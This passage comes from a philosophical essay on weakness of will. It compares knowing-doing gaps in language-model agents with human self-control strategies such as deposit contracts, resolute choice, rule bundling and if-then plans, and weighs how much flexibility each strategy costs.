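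So what a model writes early on can shape its choice, but the sentence announcing the choice usually comes too late to affect it. If we instead called the settled preference the model's judgment, the model could never act against its judgment, because the researchers measured that preference by making the model choose, and at the end of its reasoning the preference always matched the action. The same would be true of people if a person's overall judgment were the sum of the bids that determine what he does.

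If we treat a model's written conclusion as its judgment, a gap between judgment and action is possible, but we need evidence that such conclusions normally guide what the model does. The experiment with inserted reasoning provides some evidence for gpt-oss-20b. It does not show that each written conclusion includes everything that influenced the choice. Agolli argues that a model's verdict on its own reasoning may leave out information that affects its conclusions.

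### Whether any of this is akrasia

Most of the failures described so far happen before the agent reaches a verdict about what to do. JEV failed to work out which rule applied, rather than judging that the first rule applied and then choosing another action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the knowing-doing gap as a failure to carry out a procedure that the model can write correctly. Having an ordinary program run the procedure can get around this. A pupil who can explain long division but loses track of a digit has the same trouble, which isn't weakness of will.

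The effect of thinking time also suggests that the failures come from haste or poor reasoning rather than weakness of will. Reasoning before acting narrowed the gap for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3, and the smallest Gemma 2 played better when Schmied and colleagues let it write more during training. This evidence is not conclusive, because more thinking might also help a weak-willed agent by giving it time to steady itself.

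A few cases look more like akrasia. In 37% of JEV's errors on household tasks, and 48% of Clef's, the system had read all the facts and named the right sub-goal when asked separately, but did not pursue it. However, the researchers asked each question in isolation, so the system did not have its answer about the sub-goal when it chose. This is closer to Ruth forgetting her report until midnight than to her watching the film while thinking that she should write. The moves into walls have a similar weakness as evidence, because the model reported the wall in answer to a separate question.

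A better test would use verdicts that the model reaches in the same reasoning that leads to its action. In the bandit task, researchers could pick out cases where the model concluded that an untried button was best but then pressed a familiar one. They could ask it again immediately afterwards to check that its verdict had not changed. They could also vary the familiar button's recent rewards while keeping the calculation equally easy. If mismatches became more common as those rewards increased, a mistake in calculation would be a less likely explanation.

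Even then, calling the model akratic would assume that it acts freely and intentionally. Okcu and colleagues warn that they use words such as "belief" and "preference" only as labels for what they measured, not as evidence of human-like thought or intention. Dulberg and colleagues built their divided learning agents from separate decision systems, but nobody built these models that way, so we can't infer from a mismatch that one part of the model has overruled another.

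### Whether a narrower gap means less flexibility

Training that makes an agent follow its conclusions more reliably might also make it slower to abandon them. Schmied and colleagues did not test for this. Their trained models explored more than before, which is one kind of flexibility, but each button's average reward stayed the same throughout a game, so the models never had to give up a policy that had stopped working.

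In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about scientific papers, aiming to narrow the knowing-doing gap. An untrained model might correctly work out that the answer was in another section and then repeat the same search. The trained models draft a plan and then carry it out, and reinforcement learning rewards both the plan and the answer. On a score that combines accuracy with the number of steps taken, the smaller model improved by 5.5% on average and the larger by 3.2%. A narrower gap would lead to fewer wasted searches, but the score does not measure whether the models' actions match their judgments.

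This training could well make an agent rigid, because an agent that has learned to follow its draft may keep doing so after discovering that the draft was wrong. Rewarding a plan only when the final answer is correct provides some protection. But the papers do not change while the model is reading them, so success on such questions is little evidence of how the model would respond if its task changed halfway through.

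Researchers could test this by reversing the rewards in the bandit task after 25 presses, so that the best buttons became the worst. They would compare trained and untrained models on how often they acted on their conclusions, how soon those conclusions changed after the reversal, and how soon their choices followed. If training made a model act on its conclusions more often but revise them more slowly, it would have narrowed the gap but made the model less flexible. The researchers would also need to check that the trained model's conclusions before the reversal were as accurate as the untrained model's, since a model can also close the gap by rationalizing the choice it was already going to make.

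## Ways of closing the gap and what each costs

People cannot retrain themselves the way researchers retrain a language model, but they can change their surroundings, their plans or how they think about a choice. Any of these might keep Ruth at her desk when a good film is on. It matters just as much whether she would still stop writing if the client cancelled the report.

### Removing the option or adding a penalty

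In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The ropes make it impossible for him to break his resolution, but they don't improve his judgment or willpower. If the song convinces him that he should go to the Sirens, he is not akratic for staying on the ship, because he is not free to leave.

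If Ulysses had noticed a reef ahead while he was tied up, the crew could not have heard his warning and would have taken his shouting for more begging. But they could see, and the song did not affect them, so they could still respond to most surprises. Someone who binds herself alone has no crew to respond for her. If Ruth lends her television to a neighbour and the client then moves the deadline, she only misses a film on her free evening. Someone who locks up her savings and then needs an operation may lose far more.

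A *deposit contract* leaves the option open but attaches a penalty to it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a savings account to deposit money into for six months, after which they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest forfeited it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers accepted the offer. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11).

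That is a large effect, but 66% of the people who signed still failed, according to J-PAL, a research centre that summarises such trials. J-PAL also notes that some clients had frequent contact with deposit collectors, so the money may not explain the whole effect. Giné and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers had ties to a company offering commitment contracts online.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found a similar pattern among 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. She offered a random half of them an account that required fixed deposits every week or two, with a penalty they chose themselves for missing the plan, and 27% of them opened one. By the date they needed the money, about 130 days later on average, people offered this account had 429 pesos more in the bank than the control group. Another group, offered an account that restricted withdrawals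 but required no further deposits, had only 148 pesos more than the control group. Yet 55% of the clients who opened the account with required deposits defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

If illness or lost work had caused these defaults, the penalties would have been the price of flexibility. John thinks these causes unlikely, because more than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan. Random misfortunes would have stopped people at various points. She suggests that many clients chose penalties too small to overcome their temptation. Clients who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

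A slight misjudgment can make such a contract harmful. Suppose that when a deposit falls due, Ruth will value keeping the money 10 units more than depositing it. A penalty of 11 would make her deposit it. But if she expects a temptation of only 8 and sets the penalty at 9, she will keep the money and lose the 9 units, which leaves her worse off than if she had no contract. Low uptake, which *Less stick more carrot?* calls a crucial obstacle to using deposit contracts widely, may therefore partly reflect good sense. In John's experiment, people who were more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign up.

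The size of the penalty also determines which real changes Ruth can respond to. With a penalty of 11, she will miss a deposit for anything she values at more than 11 units at the time, and for nothing less. This works well if her temptations are modest and her emergencies are serious. If a craving can feel as urgent as a medical bill, no penalty will stop her from giving in to the craving without also stopping her from paying the bill.

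Ruth can limit the loss by committing only to a minimum, such as one page an evening, and deciding about a second page after writing the first. John cites theoretical work by Amador and colleagues in which the best contract for someone who values both commitment and flexibility requires a minimum level of saving in each period. Modest targets may also make a contract easier to keep. In John's review of earlier trials, follow-through rates were often well below half, but one exception combined large penalties with conservative targets that people had set for themselves.

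### Planning around one's own likely failures

A person who knows her weaknesses may not need a penalty. She can choose the best of the plans she will actually follow, as Strotz recommended, and so avoid making a resolution she expects to break. But she then treats her own future choices as facts to predict, and some philosophers think this evades responsibility for them.

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates the worry with a man who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The man agrees that he ought to save it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, as though the matter were not up to him. White thinks something is wrong with this attitude, but he does not conclude that people should never predict their own conduct. Suppose it would be good to call your mother on Mother's Day if you were kind to her, but you know from experience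 that you will probably say something cruel. White thinks it is arguably right not to call, even though nothing compels you to be cruel.

According to a well-known argument, deliberation leaves no room for prediction. If you are deciding whether to get up, the thought that you will probably stay in bed gives you no reason to do either, because you can make the prediction false by getting up. White accepts this but points out that it applies only to the choice you are making now. A prediction that you will be cruel on the phone concerns a later choice, and it can sensibly affect whether you decide to call.

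This reasoning needs some limit, or it would excuse too much. In another of White's cases, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later, so he betrays it now, when he has something to gain. White would forbid people to exploit a failure they foresee to pursue interests that a better person would have to set aside. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, give a different explanation. Hurting your mother is a bad result, and you have reason to avoid whatever would cause it. A duty of confidence works more like a rule of chess, which excludes certain moves from consideration, so a player who expects to cheat later in the game has no excuse for cheating now.

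If Ruth expects to give in on Thursday, she can ask the client for a later deadline, which is a responsible way to cope. If she invites friends round to watch the film because she will end up watching it anyway, she is using her weakness as an excuse to have what she wanted. She hasn't bound herself in either case, so she can respond freely to new information, but she gives up the best outcome, which a stronger person could have reached. She also has to predict her own behaviour accurately, and the defaults among John's savers suggest that many people cannot. If Ruth has become more reliable than she thinks, she may keep asking for extensions she no longer needs.

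### Keeping to a plan against one's present preference

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought an agent need not settle for a second-best plan. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes.

Lattimore and Hutter's game between successive selves shows the attraction of being resolute. Without resoluteness, the first self settles for an outcome worth 8 because it can't rely on the second self to wait for one worth 9. If the agent is resolute, the second self does wait. It takes 1 unit at the second step and 3 at the third. It weights those steps by 3 and 1, so they are worth 6 to it instead of zero. Both selves do better than if each planned around the other.

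The problem arises at the second step, where the second self has to accept 6 although it could take 3 units immediately, which it values at 9. McClennen can reply that an agent who reasoned from this preference would never have reached the second step with anything left to take. That gives the first self a good reason to want a resolute successor. But critics ask why the second self should act against its present preference to keep a bargain when the first self has already left it the units.

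The objection matters for weakness of will because resolute choice may close one gap by opening another. If the second self judges that taking the 3 units is best, all things considered, it can keep the resolution only by being akratic. To avoid this, the agent must treat having made the plan as a reason to carry it out, and give that reason enough weight to change the judgment. Both gaps are then closed, but the agent no longer has an overall preference to resist. McClennen's argument gives an agent a reason to want this disposition, but an agent that lacks it cannot acquire it just by accepting the argument. People do keep promises and resolutions when doing so is somewhat inconvenient, which suggests that plans can motivate them, although fear of embarrassment could also explain many of these cases.

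A resolute agent can still respond to unforeseen events. Ruth made her plan assuming that the client wanted a report, so the plan gives her no reason to continue once the client has cancelled the report. But she must be able to tell a change she didn't foresee from one she foresaw and planned to withstand.

### Treating one choice as a whole series

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005) that people stabilise their preferences by treating each choice as a precedent for similar ones. This could explain how a person keeps to a plan without binding herself in advance or acting against her present preference. If Ruth thinks that giving in tonight would show that she will give in every time, she is choosing between a series of films and a series of reports rather than between one film and one report.

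Suppose her choice between 60 units now and 100 a day later comes up every five days, again with hyperbolic discounting at *k* = 1 per day. The first pair has present values of 60 and 50, the second has 60/6 = 10 and 100/7 = 14.3, and later pairs are discounted in the same way. The table gives the total present value of each series.

| Choices in the series | Always the smaller reward | Always the larger reward |
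|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

When four choices are grouped together, the smaller rewards are still worth more in total, but when five are grouped, the larger ones are. In the first choice, the film is worth 10 units more than the report. In the next four, the report is worth more by 4.3, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.7 units. The first three of these differences add up to only 9.3, and the fourth brings the total to 11. Grouping choices would not help an exponential discounter, who ranks the two options the same way in every choice.

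Kirby and Guastello (2001), in *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control*, found that students chose larger, later rewards more often when they chose for a whole series at once, which supports the arithmetic. But when an experimenter makes one choice settle the whole series, nobody can go back on it later. Ruth can, and she will keep to her series only as long as she believes that tonight's choice predicts her future ones.

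That belief is fragile because she would rather watch the film tonight and write on the other four occasions than write every time. The present value of doing so would be 60 + 33.0 = 93.0, so she has a strong incentive to find a reason to treat tonight as an exception. If the excuse is a holiday or a headache, she can use it again in five days, and she will stop writing regularly. A person in this position does well to choose a rule with a clear boundary, since "No television until the report is finished" is harder to bend than "not too much television."

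The same mechanism can make her rigid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the client has extended the deadline, so finishing tonight would bring Ruth only 40 units tomorrow, while resting tonight would bring 50. Resting is now better even when she compares the two in advance. Tonight, writing has a present value of 20, which is 30 less than resting. If she thinks that four later choices depend on this one, they add only 11.0 in total to the value of writing, so she rests. If she thinks that ninety-nine do, they add about 34.6, so she writes. Staking more later choices on the rule therefore protects her better from temptation, but it also makes her ignore larger real changes in her situation.

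Ainslie regards compulsive behaviour as a side effect of willpower that works in this way. A person may come to care more about whether an act sets a precedent than about what it achieves, as when someone with ample savings cannot bring herself to buy a winter coat. A lapse also does more harm when a person is following a rule, because it is evidence that she will lapse again. To save the rest of the rule, she may decide that it doesn't apply in the situation where she failed, and then lose all control there. Or she may avoid noticing her lapses, since an unnoticed lapse sets no precedent. Ainslie adds that this kind of will can keep people from making the most of emotional rewards. For example, someone who counts every chapter towards a weekly reading target may finish more books but enjoy them less.

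Ainslie's method prevents broken resolutions by keeping Ruth's ranking stable. If she ranks the report first and watches the film anyway, the value she puts on the series has not motivated her to act on that ranking, and improving the ranking will not help.

### If-then plans

A person whose ranking is stable but who doesn't act on it can use a simpler remedy, which is to decide in advance when and where to begin. Psychologists call such a plan an *implementation intention*, and it takes the form "If it is eight o'clock and I have cleared the table, then I will open the report." When the cue appears, Ruth has nothing left to decide, and if the cue is familiar, she may start working as automatically as she once started watching television when she sat in her usual seat.

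In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report within two days on how they had spent Christmas Eve. About seven in ten of those who also had to choose a time and place for writing wrote it in time, compared with about a third of the others. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such planning and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

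Effects outside the laboratory can be smaller. Milkman, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, worked with a company that invited its employees to free flu vaccinations. About 33% of those who received an ordinary invitation were vaccinated. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher when the invitation also prompted employees to write down a date and time. This is a useful gain from adding one line to a letter, but most employees were still not vaccinated.

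These trials don't clearly show how much the plans help against weakness of will. Someone who means to get vaccinated but forgets has made a slip, and a plan may help mostly by reminding her. To find out whether plans also prevent akrasia, researchers would have to compare them with simple reminders and ask people, at the moment of choice, what they judged best. Ruth could aim a plan at the temptation, for example "If I think of the film, I will write one more sentence." But no plan of this kind will keep her writing if she reopens the question and decides that the film is better.

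A plan that only starts an activity takes away little flexibility. Ruth can open the report at eight and close it when the client phones. However, Masicampo and Baumeister (2012) reported in *Committed but Closed-Minded* that a specific plan could make people less likely to take an unplanned opportunity to reach the same goal. If Ruth has fixed a time and place for writing, she may waste an unexpected free hour at noon because she thinks of writing as something she does at eight.

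### Commitments with stated exceptions

An agent can make a commitment less rigid by stating when it does not apply. Ruth could resolve to write every evening unless the client changes the deadline or someone needs her urgently. Schwenkler and Bierson describe a more general method, which is to adopt a rule that excludes an action done for one kind of reason but allows it for another. If something belongs to someone else, you may not take it because you want it, but perhaps you may take it to feed a starving child. Ruth's rule might be never to stop writing merely because something else would be more enjoyable. She could then leave her desk when she smelled smoke, even if she had not thought of fires when she made the rule.

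But she must apply the rule herself, in the evening, while she wants to watch the film. Schwenkler argues in *How Temptation Works* that people often violate a decision without taking it back or even questioning it. A man who has decided to stop yelling at his children tells himself that he is only raising his voice. Another, who has decided not to drink on weekday evenings, thinks that a small glass of wine isn't really drinking. Schwenkler once planned to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He fetched coffee, checked his email, tidied his bibliography and wrote hardly anything, while believing that he was working on the paper.

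This is possible because a decision seldom settles exactly what keeping it requires. One short break is compatible with a morning's writing, and so is the next, but twenty are not. Schwenkler points out that Holton's advice not to reconsider doesn't help here, because the person never reconsiders. He also isn't akratic in the standard sense, since he usually doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. But there is still a judgment-action gap, because he could have done what he resolved to do and did something else. Each stated exception creates another opportunity to fail in this way, because a tempted person can apply it too generously.

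In the earlier example of a hundred evenings, whether Ruth should allow exceptions depends on how well she recognises them. Under the strict rule of never stopping, she lost 60 units over the ten evenings when she should have stopped. Suppose instead that she allows exceptions and recognises all ten real ones, but loses 2 units each time she mistakes the film for an exception on the other ninety evenings. If she makes this mistake on 5% of the ninety, she loses only 9 units. If temptation raises the rate to 40%, she loses 72, more than under the strict rule. Allowing exceptions is better only if the rate is below a third.

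The relevant error rate is the one she has when the film is about to start, so asking her before dinner how well she can recognise an exception would be misleading. She can lower that rate by defining exceptions in terms of facts that her wishes cannot alter, such as "unless the client writes to move the deadline" rather than "unless I am too tired to write well". If messages and phone calls covered eight of the ten real exceptions and she never mistook them, she would lose 12 units, all from the two evenings that her list did not cover. She could also let someone who has no interest in the film decide, as Ulysses left the steering to his crew. This works if that person is available quickly and knows what she knows.

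### Whether complete self-control would be safe

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, doubted that an agent should want direct control over itself. He describes trying to work on a problem while bored and sleepy. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, which made him angry enough to stay awake, although the problem did not interest Challenger. Minsky asks why a person should need such a trick instead of simply switching off the sleepiness.

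He answers, and repeats in *Emotional Exploitation*, that direct control would be too dangerous. If the part of us that wants to work could turn off hunger, we might starve, and if it could turn off sleep, we would probably wear out our bodies. He thinks holding one's breath becomes distressing for the same reason. On this view, our methods of self-control are clumsy because a safeguard keeps us from controlling such urges directly.

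The argument is convincing against letting a single goal control the systems that serve all the others. It is weaker against letting a best judgment control them, because a best judgment is supposed to take hunger and tiredness into account along with work. If Ruth always weighed these correctly, she could safely switch off her hunger and tiredness. But at three in the morning, absorbed in her report, she may badly underestimate how tired she is, and then she is better off being unable to stay awake just by deciding to. As with giving an agent's self-assessment a veto over its conclusions, the value of this control depends on how often the judgment is right when it conflicts with hunger or tiredness.

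People have some control over these signals. They can stay up for a night with a sick child or hold their breath under water for a minute, but the signal grows stronger until they give way. An artificial agent could work similarly. Its judgment could override a warning for a limited time, but it would need independent confirmation to go on longer. Minsky gives no measurements that would show where to set such limits. His argument also doesn't show that weakness of will is useful, because someone who falls asleep at her desk against her will is not akratic.

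The remedies prevent different failures, so the best one for Ruth depends on whether she tends to change her mind, fail to act on her decisions, or make exceptions too easily.

| Remedy | Gap it can close | Flexibility lost | When the loss is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the option | Akrasia and broken resolutions, by making the lapse impossible | All use of the option, even when it becomes the right one | The period is short, or someone untempted can release the agent |
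| Deposit or penalty | Akrasia and broken resolutions, if the penalty outweighs the temptation | Responses to real changes worth less than the penalty | Temptations are modest and real emergencies are large |
| Planning around future choices | Broken resolutions, by not making those the agent would break | Little freedom to respond, but the best plan is out of reach | The agent predicts itself well and the second-best plan is nearly as good |
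| Resolute choice | Broken resolutions, but with akrasia in their place unless the plan also changes the verdict | Responses to changes the agent wrongly thinks it foresaw | The agent can tell unforeseen changes from foreseen temptations |
| Grouping choices under a rule | Broken resolutions caused by nearness | Reasonable exceptions that might set a precedent | Real exceptions are rare or easy to tell from excuses |
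| If-then plans | Akrasia in getting started, though much of the benefit may come from preventing slips | Unplanned opportunities to reach the goal | The plan only starts an activity that the agent can stop |
| Stated exceptions | Broken resolutions, if the agent applies the exceptions honestly | Responses to changes that the exceptions do not cover | Outside facts or an untempted person determine when an exception applies |
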